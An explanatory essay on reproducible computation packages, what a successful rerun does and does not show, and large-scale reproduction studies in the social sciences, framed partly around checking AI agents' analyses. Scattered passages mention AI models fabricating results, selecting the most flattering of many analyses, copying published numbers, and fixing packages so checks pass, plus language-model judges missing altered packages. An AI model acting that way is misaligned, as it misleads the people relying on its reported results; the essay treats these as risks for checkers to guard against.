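# Reproducible Computation Packages as Evidence for Empirical and Scientific Claims

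## What a reproducible computation package contains and why AI models are asked for one

A reproducible computation package is a bundle of code, data, software environment and instructions that another person can use to regenerate the numbers behind an empirical claim. Scientists have exchanged them since the early 1990s. The producer makes the claim and assembles the package, and the checker decides whether to accept them. Either may be a person or an AI model. Rerunning a package means running the supplied code and data and comparing the output with the reported result.

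Now that AI models carry out whole analyses, packages have a second use, which is to let non-experts check that a model's code produces the result it reported. Suppose a model reports that a job-training scheme raised participants' earnings by 4.2%. The official who asked for the estimate may not know enough statistics to judge the comparison group or have time to read several thousand lines of code, but she can run a program and see whether it prints 4.2. In *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) likewise observed of human research that judging whether a computation is reproducible doesn't require an expert and that "a clerk can do it". It is harder to say how much this check shows about the effect of job training.

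### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

Researchers have long used these words inconsistently. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) concedes that some of the organisation's own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. Nosek, Errington and colleagues, in *A Brief Glossary of Terms about Repeatability* (2025), try to settle the usage:

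- **Reproducibility** concerns the same question, the same data and the same analysis.
- **Robustness** concerns the same question and the same data, with justifiable alternative analyses.
- **Replicability** concerns the same question with independent data.

In the job-training case, rerunning the model's package tests reproducibility, choosing the comparison group by another defensible method tests robustness, and evaluating a later intake of trainees tests replicability. The glossary adds "repeatability" as an umbrella term for all three, which can confuse readers who come from programming. Benureau and Rougier (2018), in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, call code repeatable if it merely gives the same result more than once.

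A package directly supports reproducibility. It also makes robustness checks easier, since the checker can alter the code and run it again. It helps with replicability only by providing a ready-made analysis, and somebody still has to collect the new data.

### Origins of the practice

The idea came out of a geophysics laboratory at Stanford. Schwab and colleagues recall that in the mid-1980s, its researchers usually could not redo their own computations a few months after finishing a project. Jon Claerbout, who led the work, proposed in *Active documents and reproducible results* that authors attach a button to each figure caption to let readers recalculate the figure from its data, parameters and programs.

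By 1992 the laboratory had a procedure for testing reproducibility. A "burn" command deleted every figure labeled "reproducible", a search checked for any that remained, and a "build" command regenerated them. The checker then looked through the document to see whether the figures were back. Deleting them first prevented an old file from passing for a new result. Figures that depended on proprietary software or unusual hardware were labeled "nonreproducible". In one progress report with 18 authors, somewhat more than half of the 246 illustrations were reproducible.

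Buckheit and Donoho brought the practice to statistics in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (1995). They summarized Claerbout's view in the slogan that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", while the scholarship itself is the software environment and the instructions that generated the figures. Much of their case rests on embarrassing anecdotes. In one, a composite of two real incidents, a researcher admitted that he had forgotten which parameters produced the best picture in his published paper and could not recreate it. Their package, WaveLab, had a directory for each of their articles with the code for its figures.

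Peng (2011), in *Reproducible Research in Computational Science*, justified the practice more modestly, arguing that reproducibility can serve as a minimum standard when full replication is impractical, as with a sky survey or a decades-long health study. The journal *Biostatistics*, where Peng was an associate editor, began applying this standard in July 2009. If authors requested it, an editor ran their code on their data, and the journal printed an "R" on articles that passed. Over two years, 21 of 125 articles carried some mark for data, code or both, and five earned the "R". No submission to this review had failed, but the authors had volunteered, and Peng called the sample small. He also warned that a reproducible analysis may still be wrong.

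The demand now extends to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a long task. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process and found that 83% released code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) says that agents differ from earlier producers of results because a language model may give a different answer each time. It says other researchers should therefore be able to recover the results from data, scripts and output without the model or the original team. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) proposes that earth science journals extend their existing data and code requirements so that authors who used an agent submit its generated code, a log of its tool calls, the data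 versions and the computing environment.

### The parts of a package

Most packages combine the following parts, though few contain all of them.

| Part | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Raw data or analysis data | The observations from which the computation starts. Raw data are as first collected; analysis data are what remains after cleaning, merging and exclusion. |
| Code | Every step from the data to the reported number, including choices that the written report omits |
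| Pinned environment | The exact versions of all the software that the code uses |
| Random seeds | The sequence of "random" numbers that the program draws |
| One entry command | The order of the steps and the settings for each |
| Expected outputs | The numbers, tables and figures that a rerun should give |
| Tolerance | The difference between reported and rerun values that counts as agreement |
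| Claim-to-output map | The particular output on which each statement in the report rests |

A seed is the starting value of a random-number generator. Seeds matter because many analyses split data at random or estimate uncertainty by repeated random sampling, and the same seed gives the same draws when the software is the same. Results can still differ slightly between processors that round or add numbers differently.

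Producers often add hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, so a checker can use it to confirm that she has the same data the producer listed. A matching hash is not evidence that the data are correct.

A package should state its expected outputs together with a tolerance. *Learning from reproducing computational results* describes attempts to reproduce seven published articles, in which some results were numerically identical and some figures were only visually similar. It recommends transparency, ease of execution, and code that is as deterministic as possible. If the producer states no tolerance, the checker has to decide whether 4.1 is close enough to 4.2 after seeing the discrepancy, when she may already have a preference about the answer.

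For a reader who can't follow the code, the claim-to-output map is the most important part of the package. Without it, she may regenerate forty tables and not know which one contains the 4.2. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that agents should record the evidence for each claim as they work, and cites audits of AI-produced manuscripts that found inconsistent numbers and unsupported statements. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of an AI pipeline called Praxa, provides an example of such a package. Its archive holds a ledger of claims, a map for tracing them, records of the software environment and a second program that checks the arithmetic. Three commands run the principal analyses, and the instructions advise starting with the packaged data and checking their hashes. AI tools assisted with the paper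 and its code, and the paper states that its extra rounds of verification came from the same workflow and were not reviews by independent scientists.

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose that AI agents also supply a list, fixed before execution, of every run the study should contain. If the plan has 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record must account for all 24, so that failed runs cannot be left out of the average unnoticed. They want this list because a missing item may leave no trace in the package. They built eight pairs of intact and altered study packages and gave each package separately to 18 language-model judges. When an alteration left a contradiction inside the package, such as a hash that did not match its file, 16 to 18 judges flagged it. Only one judge flagged a package that lacked a required metrics file. The judges had not seen the list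 of requirements, and eight pairs made for the test are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the example illustrates why the expected outputs must be written down.

### Levels of pinning, and how each decays

Software changes, so code that ran in March may fail or give a different answer in October. Producers guard against this with progressively stricter records.

The simplest is a version list, a text file that names each package the code uses and its version. It is short and anyone can read it. But it often omits the packages that those packages depend on, as well as the underlying system libraries, so two people who install from it in different years may end up with different software.

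A container image is a snapshot of a whole file system, including the program, its libraries and its settings. Docker, the best-known tool for making one, builds the image from a recipe called a Dockerfile. Rebuilding from the recipe may not reproduce the original image, although some guides for scientists treat sharing either one as equivalent. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) tested this in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, using 5,298 builds that had succeeded on the code-hosting site GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 72% of the recipes still produced an image. The team could compare installed packages for 1,096 rebuilt images and their originals, and only 70 pairs had the same versions throughout. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

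One common cause is a recipe that installs whatever version of a component is current. Stricter recipes help somewhat. For example, 88% of the recipes for Docker's official images still built. But the recommended practices, including explicit version numbers, explained little of the variation between projects.

Keeping the image itself avoids this drift, provided that the image survives. Malka and colleagues looked for 3,620 images at their original addresses and found that 2,079 were gone. Those images came from ordinary software projects, whose old images routinely disappear, and a research archive that promises permanent storage should do better. Stored images also usually run on only one family of processors, and their binary files are hard to inspect. A producer would be wise to deposit the image for others to run and the recipe for them to read.

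A stricter test is whether a rebuilt image matches the original bit for bit, which would let a checker confirm by hash that an image came from its stated recipe. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with Dockerfiles. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those were bitwise reproducible without changes to the build setup. An ordinary rerun doesn't need a bitwise match, because timestamps and leftover log files can break one without affecting any result.

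Functional package managers, mainly Nix and Guix, record the entire tree of dependencies. Each package's definition specifies its source code by hash, its build options and every other package needed to build it. The results are much better. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports an attempt to rebuild 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the Nix collection. About 99.8% built, and the share that matched bit for bit rose from 69% for the 2017 snapshot to 91% for 2023. An earlier paper, *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024), gives an even higher figure, 99.94% of some 14,000 packages from a six-year-old snapshot, but a member of the Guix community on the Reproducible Builds mailing list understood it to describe downloading prebuilt binaries again, not building from source.

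These systems also decay. Guix's *Adventures on the quest for long-term reproducible deployment* (2024) describes "time traps", build processes that fail after a certain date even though the recipe hasn't changed. Source code also disappears from the internet. The same article reports that source code was archived for 94% of the packages Guix offered in January 2024 and 72% of those it offered in May 2019. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, keeps copies under identifiers derived from their content, much like hashes. New hardware can also prevent a build. Hinsen (2022), in *A real-life test of long-term reproducibility*, mentions a numerical library that would not build on processors newer than the library.

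A stored container image is probably enough for an official who reruns a model's analysis within a few weeks. The stricter systems are worth the extra effort when someone may reopen the question years later.

### Where the rerun starts

Two packages can both reproduce the 4.2% but differ greatly in how much of the analysis a rerun repeats. If the job-training package starts from raw data, such as the enrolment and payroll files the agencies delivered, a rerun merges the files, removes duplicates, applies the exclusions and then estimates the effect. If it starts from analysis data, a clean table with one row per person, a rerun repeats only the estimation. If the merge matched some trainees with the wrong payroll records, the error is already in that table and the program still prints 4.2. If the package starts from stored results, such as a file of saved estimates, a rerun tests little beyond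 the final arithmetic and whether the numbers were copied correctly into the report.

Producers sometimes have good reasons to start late, such as confidential records or the cost of the computation. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, recommend a late start as a fallback for machine-learning conferences. Authors would submit their model's prediction files and the scoring code, and a reviewer would recompute the scores. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, a short script took about five minutes to check and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. The check catches mistakes in scoring and reporting but can't establish where the predictions came from, and Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that an author could forge the files. If authors also supply the trained model, the reviewer can generate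 the predictions herself, which moves the start back one step, but she still can't tell which data the model was trained on.

The same issue is more acute when AI agents do the research. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing such agents, distinguishes replaying a decision from stored evidence, which is deterministic and needs no internet connection, from producing fresh evidence, which requires the specified model and environment. A similar distinction applies whenever a language model does part of the analysis. If a model sorted the trainees' former occupations into categories, it might sort a few differently when asked again, and the provider may have withdrawn it. The package therefore stores the categories, and the rerun uses them without regenerating them.

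Even a package that starts from raw data starts after the data were collected, so running it cannot confirm that the payroll office sent every record.

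## What follows, and what does not, from a successful rerun

When the official runs the job-training package and sees it print 4.2, she learns something exact but narrow. Call the program *f*, the software environment *E*, the data *D*, the reported result *y* and the tolerance *t*. A successful rerun shows that *f*, run in *E* on *D*, gives a value within *t* of *y*:

|*f*(*D*, *E*) − *y*| ≤ *t*

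The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) also defines reproducibility this way, and nothing in the definition concerns trainees or their earnings. To conclude that the scheme raised earnings by 4.2%, the official needs further premises about the data, the code and the method, which her rerun doesn't test.

### What a rerun rules out

A rerun catches reported numbers that the computation doesn't produce, whether someone mistyped them, copied them from an old draft or made them up. Careful reading often misses these errors. Keita and Homan (2026) illustrate this in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* with two tables of accuracy scores for a text classifier. They ask the reader to pick the one from a real experiment, then reveal that both are fabricated.

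A rerun would expose a table of false scores only if the package computes the scores. A program that only prints "4.2", or reads that number from a file of saved results, will pass on any computer and at any tolerance.

Packages of the second kind are common, and their producers often identify them as such. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a single command that rebuilds the paper's figures and a table, byte for byte, from stored counts and ratings. It also states that the repository alone can't regenerate those records. For *More Context, Same Budget* (2026), an independent verifier recomputed the reported results from a sealed package that did not contain the source documents. The paper calls this evidence of "result identity and numerical consistency" and says that nobody should describe the work as fully reproducible.

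The official doesn't need to read any code to guard against the crudest failure, a package that merely repeats a stored result. She can delete the old output files before the rerun, as Claerbout's laboratory did. She can also double every trainee's earnings in the input. If the program still prints 4.2, it isn't computing that number from those earnings. If the package contains no earnings to change, the computation starts at a later stage than she thought. If the number changes, she learns only that the output depends on the data, possibly in the wrong way.

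Copying is a particular worry when an AI model reproduces a published study, because the model may already have the answer. The grading scheme in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives no credit if there is evidence that the model recalled, copied or looked up the published number. However, the judge works from the model's written report and doesn't inspect the full code or rerun it, so it could miss copying that left no trace in the report.

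Keita and Homan also object that working code shows only that a package can produce results, not that it produced the ones in the paper. An author could submit code that gives plausible output but report numbers from a luckier run. Keita and Homan therefore want evidence of execution identity, meaning evidence that the reported result came from this particular code and data. I don't expect this gap to matter much if the program is deterministic and the checker compares the numbers, because a matching number follows from the code and data regardless of who first obtained it. The gap matters more when results vary between runs and the tolerance is wide enough to accept a lucky one.

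### The premises between the output and the claim

At least five premises separate the printed 4.2 from the claim about the scheme.

| Premise | How it could fail in the job-training case | What a rerun does |
|---|---|---|
| The data are genuine and complete | The payroll office left out trainees who lost their jobs | Neither tests it nor makes it inspectable |
| The code does what the report describes | The report excludes people over 60 and the code excludes people over 50 | Makes it inspectable |
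| The method suits the question | The trainees were more motivated than the comparison group | Makes it partly inspectable |
| The producer did not choose the analysis for its result | The model tried twenty comparison groups and kept the most flattering | Neither, if the package holds only the final analysis |
| The result supports the wording of the claim | The 4.2% applies to people who finished the course, and the report says "participants" | Makes it inspectable |

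A rerun tests none of the five, but it makes reading the code worthwhile by showing that the code produces the 4.2. Without a rerun, a checker could spend a day studying a program that had nothing to do with that number.

The program takes the data *D* as given. A checker who has the file can look for duplicate rows or impossible wages, but cannot tell well-made false records from true ones or examine records that are missing.

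The National Academies point out that if the source code contains a mistake, a second researcher who runs it will get the same incorrect result. This problem is more pressing when AI produces the code. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, note that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. Reading the code may reveal this, but the result also depends on the underlying statistical software, which few checkers read. *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results* therefore argues that a result deserves trust only after people have obtained it several times with completely different software and methods. Few published results would meet that standard, but a milder version is practical. A second programmer can write the analysis afresh from the report's description and compare the answers, which,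 unlike a rerun, tests whether the code matches the description.

Leek and Peng (2015) note in *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong* that a reproducible analysis can still have problems such as confounding, poor study design and missing data. Confounding occurs when another factor, such as motivation, affects both who joins the scheme and what they earn. The code shows which people the model compared, but a checker also needs to know how people came to enrol to judge whether the comparison is fair. Peng (2026) adds in *Beyond Reproducible Research* that code records what an analyst did but not why. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* therefore treats a matching number as a failed reproduction if the method is invalid or unclearly reported. *FactReview* (2026) counts a run as evidence only if its dataset, metric and model match the claim.

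**Choice of analysis.** A package will rerun perfectly even if the model tried twenty comparison groups and packaged only one, a practice that produces false positives. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) asks producers to fix their comparison, stopping rule and statistical test before they see any outcomes, and it doesn't let exploratory runs establish a confirmatory claim. The checker still needs evidence that the plan came first. Keita and Homan propose that an independent service log every run made under an observing program, including failed and interrupted ones, but they concede that it would miss runs made elsewhere. The checker can also try other comparison groups herself. She won't learn how the producer chose, but if the estimate stays near 4.2, the choice matters less.

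The same output can lie behind "Trainees earned 4.2% more" and "the scheme raised earnings by 4.2%", though only the second is a causal claim. Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, warn that using reproducibility as a surrogate for truth can cause misunderstandings. They separately discuss inferential reproducibility, which is roughly whether people draw similar conclusions from the same or similar results. Scientifically Sound's summary of their article, also titled *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017), calls this much harder to determine but perhaps more important. The official can check some of the wording herself without reading code. For example, she can notice that a column headed "completers" can't support a sentence about everyone who enrolled.

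Producers can turn some of these premises into tests. Peng (2026) proposes that analysts write their assumptions into the program as checks that stop the program if an assumption fails. In his example, a column counts as having no missing values only if it contains neither the software's missing-value marker nor the number −99, which some datasets use for the same purpose. If the program finishes, the reader knows that the condition held, even if she never sees the data. The job-training package could likewise stop if any trainee appeared twice after the merge. A program can only test assumptions against the file, so it can't check whether motivated people were more likely to enrol. The producer also still decides which conditions to include.

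### How much a pass should raise confidence

Peng and Hicks (2020), in *Reproducible Research*, remark that running a process and seeing exactly the expected result gives very little new information. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little. Let *p* be the checker's probability that the claim is true before the rerun, *a* the share of true claims whose packages pass, and *b* the share of false claims whose packages pass. After a pass, her probability should be

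*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose a reader's confidence in a claim before the rerun, *p*, is 0.30, and that true claims pass with probability *a* = 0.95 and false claims with probability *b* = 0.85. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 are true and 285 of those pass, while 700 are false and 595 of those pass. So 285 of the 880 passing claims are true, and a pass raises her confidence from 0.30 to about 0.32. If only 40% of false claims pass, 285 of the 565 passing claims are true, and a pass raises her confidence to about 0.50.

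The table keeps the same starting point and varies only the pass rate for false claims. All the rates are illustrative.

| Share of false claims that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

In the second row, a failure is much more informative than a pass, provided that packages for true claims rarely fail. That condition doesn't hold where packages often break for mundane reasons such as a missing file or an outdated library. Peng and Hicks also note that a claim from an irreproducible study may be true, even though the study provides no evidence for it.

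The evidential value of a pass therefore depends on how easily a false claim gets a working package, which depends on why claims are false. Suppose some false claims rest on a number that the computation doesn't produce, and 5% of these pass. The rest have a correctly computed number but bad data or an unsuitable method, and 95% of these pass, the same as for true claims. If 85% of all false claims pass, then one in nine has a bad number; if 40% pass, about six in ten do. Reruns are most useful where invented or garbled numbers are the main problem, and least useful where producers compute carefully but reason badly.

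AI producers could raise or lower the rate. Kong and colleagues report that leading language models still fabricate results under scientific pressure, and a rerun is well suited to catching that. But an agent can also run its own package before handing it over and repair whatever fails. Nearly every package would then pass, whether or not its claim was true. The requirement might still help by forcing the agent to correct its numbers, but the checker would learn little more about the claim from her own rerun. Packages are also becoming cheap to produce. The AI Scientist, one system in the survey, generated complete papers for about $15 each, so a package is weaker evidence of a careful producer than it once was.

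A package that uses the wrong comparison group gives the same answer every time it is run, so ten reruns don't provide ten times the evidence. New data can provide much stronger evidence. The Center for Open Science cautions that successful reproduction does not by itself imply successful replication.

### Certification against inspection

A successful rerun says little about whether the claim is true, so the case for requiring packages has to rest largely on something else. Leek and Peng doubt that packages address the main problem. They argue that reproducibility helps people find bad analyses sooner but doesn't prevent them, and that referees and editors often lack the time or training to spot them. They would put more effort into prevention, by training more analysts and testing experimentally which methods people with basic knowledge can use correctly. They admit that mass training may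 also produce people with enough skill to analyse data but not enough to avoid mistakes. Peng (2015), in *Is Reproducibility as Effective as Disclosure?*, predicts that reproducibility won't "even make a dent" in the crisis of confidence in science.

The defenders value a package because other people can find the errors in it. Buckheit and Donoho wanted the full source code open to inspection, modification and use with other settings, which goes well beyond regenerating the same figure. Victoria Stodden, a statistician and former student of Donoho's, argues in *Trust Your Science?* that when two programs that supposedly implement the same method give different results, nobody can resolve the difference without the code and data. The National Academies warn that reproduced results can be wrong, then immediately say that transparency lets other researchers detect the mistake. They cite an economist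 whose attempt to reproduce earlier results exposed errors in a widely used statistics program.

Both sides cite a 2006 study by Potti and colleagues, since retracted, that claimed to predict from gene activity which patients would respond to chemotherapy. Keith Baggerly and colleagues spent more than 1,500 hours trying to reproduce it, and matched the results only by deliberately introducing errors into the analysis. Stodden (2013) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that many scientists believed routine access to the data and software would have exposed the errors well before clinical trials began. Peng and Hicks think such access might have saved a few months, since the first published criticism appeared within about a year anyway. They also cite reporting that the investigators knew of numerous errors and regarded them as "differences of opinion", in which case requiring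 them to publish the code would not have made them fix the errors.

The case is evidence against the idea that openness prevents bad analysis, but it supports the narrower argument that openness helps others detect it. A working package would have spared Baggerly's team much of the reconstruction, and a delay of a few months matters when patients are about to enter a trial. Peng (2015), writing in *Significance*, says that critics could identify so many errors in this case, and in a disputed study of government debt and growth, because the analyses were reproducible.

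Peng and Hicks give another example in which the original work held up. Two American studies in the 1990s linked air pollution to mortality, and when the Environmental Protection Agency relied on these studies, critics demanded the data. The data were confidential, so the Health Effects Institute recruited an outside team to examine them. The team obtained a relative risk (the ratio of death rates between more and less polluted places) of 1.28 where one study had reported 1.26, and 1.18 where the other had reported 1.17. Peng and Hicks say one could argue that this part taught scientists little. The team learned more by changing the analysis. It found that neighbouring places resembled one another in both pollution and mortality, which the original analysis had not considered. Allowing for this somewhat reduced the estimated effects but did not change the main conclusions.

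Both camps agree that a rerun doesn't certify a claim. They differ over how much openness will achieve in practice, which depends on whether anyone competent looks. Peng (2026) observes that sharing code and data proves nothing at the moment of sharing and leaves verification to third parties. Their burden is growing. Kong and colleagues describe an automated system, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, less than a sixth of the time Baggerly's team spent on one investigation. An official who can't read code knows only that the program prints 4.2, but she can benefit from an open package if a statistician examines it for her, as the outside team did with the pollution studies.

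## Large studies that reran published research

The previous section's arithmetic used illustrative pass rates. Several teams have measured actual pass rates by rerunning published studies, sometimes hundreds at a time. They found that a complete package usually reproduces the published numbers, but in most fields few papers come with one.

### How often published results reproduce

The broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 865 researchers examined the credibility of social and behavioural science. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals, published between 2009 and 2018. They looked for the data in each article and online, and emailed the author if they couldn't find it. They obtained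 data for 144 papers, or 24%. The share was 54% in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education.

For another 38 papers, the team found the original sources, such as census files, so it could try to rebuild the dataset. Analysts tested 143 of these 182 papers. They rated a claim as precisely reproducible if every statistic they checked matched the published one, including the sample size, the effect and the P value. (A P value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is below 0.05.) A claim was approximately reproducible if the effect and other statistics were within 15% of the published values and the P value was within 0.05 of the published one. Under this tolerance, the job-training estimate of 4.2% would pass if the rerun gave anything from about 3.6% to 4.8%, even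 if the P value rose from 0.03 to 0.07 and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Overall, 53.6% of the tested papers reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the rates depended heavily on what the authors had shared. The data-only row below comes from the study's accepted manuscript, whose other figures differ from the published ones by up to three percentage points.

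| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 77% | 91% |
| Authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Public sources, from which they rebuilt the dataset | 11% | 38% |

A report that only names its public data sources puts a checker in the situation described in the last row. She has to guess how the authors merged, cleaned and excluded records, so a failure may only mean that her choices differed from theirs. Even when the analysts had both data and code, they often had to adapt the code. Only 63% of the papers with both reproduced with little more effort than running the code.

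The 73.5% rate excludes papers that nobody could test. If those papers count as unverified, 17.5% of the 600 reproduced at least approximately. The lower rate is a better measure of how much of this literature an outsider can confirm, while the higher rate better reflects how often authors report their results accurately, though papers with available data may not be typical. The scoring was also generous, because the study kept the most favourable outcome when several teams tried the same claim.

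Missing material has long been the main obstacle. *Push button replication* (Wood, Müller and Brown, 2018) describes an early study of an economics journal that required authors to archive their data and code. Only 69 of 186 articles met the requirement, and the study's team could reproduce 14 of those. In *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues (2021) recovered data for 30% of 560 papers and found that recovery halved with every six years since publication. They estimated that 96% of results would agree with the published ones when the data were usable and the analysis was clearly described.

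Checkers who have a paper's data but not its code may still be unable to reproduce its results. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* describes an attempt to do so for 25 psychology articles that had earned a badge for posting data. The checkers reproduced the results of nine without help and six more after consulting the authors. They attributed the failures mainly to unclear descriptions of the analysis, and the remaining discrepancies did not appear to affect the articles' conclusions.

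### Journals that require packages

Reruns succeed more often where journals require packages. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) tested 110 articles from 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to post data and code. Independent teams reproduced the results of 85% of the articles. The teams corrected file paths and installed missing software, and did not count these problems as failures.

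The teams graded each package on a ten-level scale. At level 5, the analysis data and code reproduce the published results. At level 10, the results also reproduce from the raw data. The 85% figure counts packages at either level, so it includes many whose cleaning and merging nobody could repeat. Brodeur and colleagues report that about 30% of packages had both raw data and cleaning code in their main text, but about 45% in their methods section. By either figure, the teams' checks of most packages started from the analysis data.

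Brodeur and colleagues say that their sample is highly selective and may give an optimistic upper bound. Most of the teams worked at "replication games", one-day events run by the Institute for Replication, a research network. A team typically picked one study from a shortlist of about five in its subfield, a process that favoured studies with public data. About a quarter of the teams said that their choice was influenced by how long a reproduction would take. Only 3.6% said they chose a paper because they doubted its results, so there is little sign that teams sought out bad work. More importantly, staff at most of these journals had already run the code before publication. The 85% is therefore largely the success rate of a second rerun, which makes it surprising that 15% fell short.

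Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, sampled papers at random instead of letting teams choose them, and gave the work to an AI system. They drew 384 quantitative papers from three leading political science journals, eight per journal for each year from 2010 to 2025. A language model, Claude, directs the workflow by interpreting error messages and selecting among prepared repairs, while ordinary code does all the calculations. The workflow downloads each paper's package, runs all of its code and records every regression coefficient, which measures how strongly one variable is associated with another. It then rounds these coefficients to the precision of the printed ones and looks for exact matches.

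Authors had posted no package for 109 of the 384 papers, and another 24 relied on restricted data. Of the remaining 251, 237 (94%) reproduced fully, meaning that the rerun matched every coefficient in the main regression tables. The median time for papers that went through the whole process was less than ten minutes. The appendix lists 15 papers with unresolved gaps, most of which involve missing or restricted files or output that the workflow could not interpret. Only one of the 15 had code that ran but produced coefficients different from those in the paper.

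The 94% may be somewhat too high. The workflow compares each printed coefficient with all the coefficients the code produces, so a short number such as 0.02 could match one from the wrong table by chance. Xu and Yang describe human review of the failures, which would catch papers wrongly failed but not papers wrongly passed. They also excluded standard errors (which measure the uncertainty of each estimate), figures, and simulations. A wrong standard error could therefore make a weak result look conclusive without changing the verdict. The rate for the full sample, however, is too low because the workflow did not fetch public data that authors had omitted from their packages.

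### Errors behind matching numbers

Brodeur and colleagues also looked for coding errors and found them in 26 of the 110 articles, not counting trivial problems such as missing software. One analysis contained a very large number of duplicated observations. Others mislabelled which people or places had received the treatment, or used a different model from the one in the article. Many of the errors were minor, and not all changed a study's conclusions. The true number of articles with errors is probably higher, because the teams could have missed some and often had no raw data or cleaning code to examine. Journal staff don't look for coding errors when they rerun a package.

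Some teams also rewrote the analysis, either in different statistical software or without looking at the original code. In 23 such rewrites, they found major differences in three and minor differences in ten. The teams chose which analyses to rewrite, so these proportions may not hold for other papers.

The teams also changed the analyses to see whether the results were robust. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% remained significant in the same direction. The rate was 78% when the teams redefined the main explanatory variable, but only 45% when they redefined the outcome. However, the median re-estimated effect was 99% the size of the published one. The job-training official could therefore see a reproducible 4.2 lose its statistical significance if an analyst measured earnings differently, say by the month instead of the year.

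Teams with more coding experience found lower robustness rates, which Brodeur and colleagues interpret as a sign that experts are better at detecting fragile results. Experienced teams were less likely than others to choose a paper because they doubted it, which suggests they weren't picking weaker papers. If Brodeur and colleagues are right, more expert teams would have found a rate below 72%.

Xu and Yang's second exercise shows a deeper problem that can remain even when a rerun reproduces the results exactly. They examined 92 studies that used instrumental variables, a technique for estimating causal effects without an experiment. One asked whether the size of a polling station affects vote buying in Colombia. Station size could be related to vote buying for many reasons, so the study's author used only the variation that came from a legal maximum on size, which served as the instrument.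 This works if the maximum affects vote buying only through station size, an assumption that nobody can test directly when there is only one instrument.

The workflow reproduced the published estimates whenever the materials were available. Across 215 analyses, the median instrumental-variable estimate was three times as large as the one from ordinary regression. In the non-experimental studies, the gap was larger when the instrument was more weakly connected to the supposed cause, but studies whose instrument came from an experiment showed no such pattern. Xu and Yang conclude that many of the non-experimental estimates rest on fragile assumptions. The two methods can measure effects on different people, which could explain the gap in any one study even if its assumptions hold, but this would not obviously produce the pattern across studies.

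### Whether reproducible findings also replicate

SCORE also tested whether findings hold in new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, usually with samples large enough to detect the original effect with near certainty. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the team selected only positive results, which are more likely than others to be overestimates. The replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success.

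The 49% that replicated and the 74% that reproduced come from studies that tested different selections of papers, so comparing them doesn't show that a third of reproducible findings fail to replicate. Brodeur and colleagues reported a replication rate of 87% when their teams added new data, such as later waves of a survey. The 87% is based on 370 estimates, almost all in economics, and many came from the same articles, so they are not all independent findings.

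In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) examined whether findings that pass one test are more likely to pass another. They calculated the three pairwise correlations between reproducibility, robustness and replicability in the SCORE data and obtained 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Even with the strongest correlation, one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. The estimates are uncertain, and Abatayo and colleagues think the correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably wrong. SCORE chose claims for robustness testing partly because they had already reproduced, and if nearly all the claims in a comparison have reproduced, there is little variation in reproducibility to correlate with robustness.

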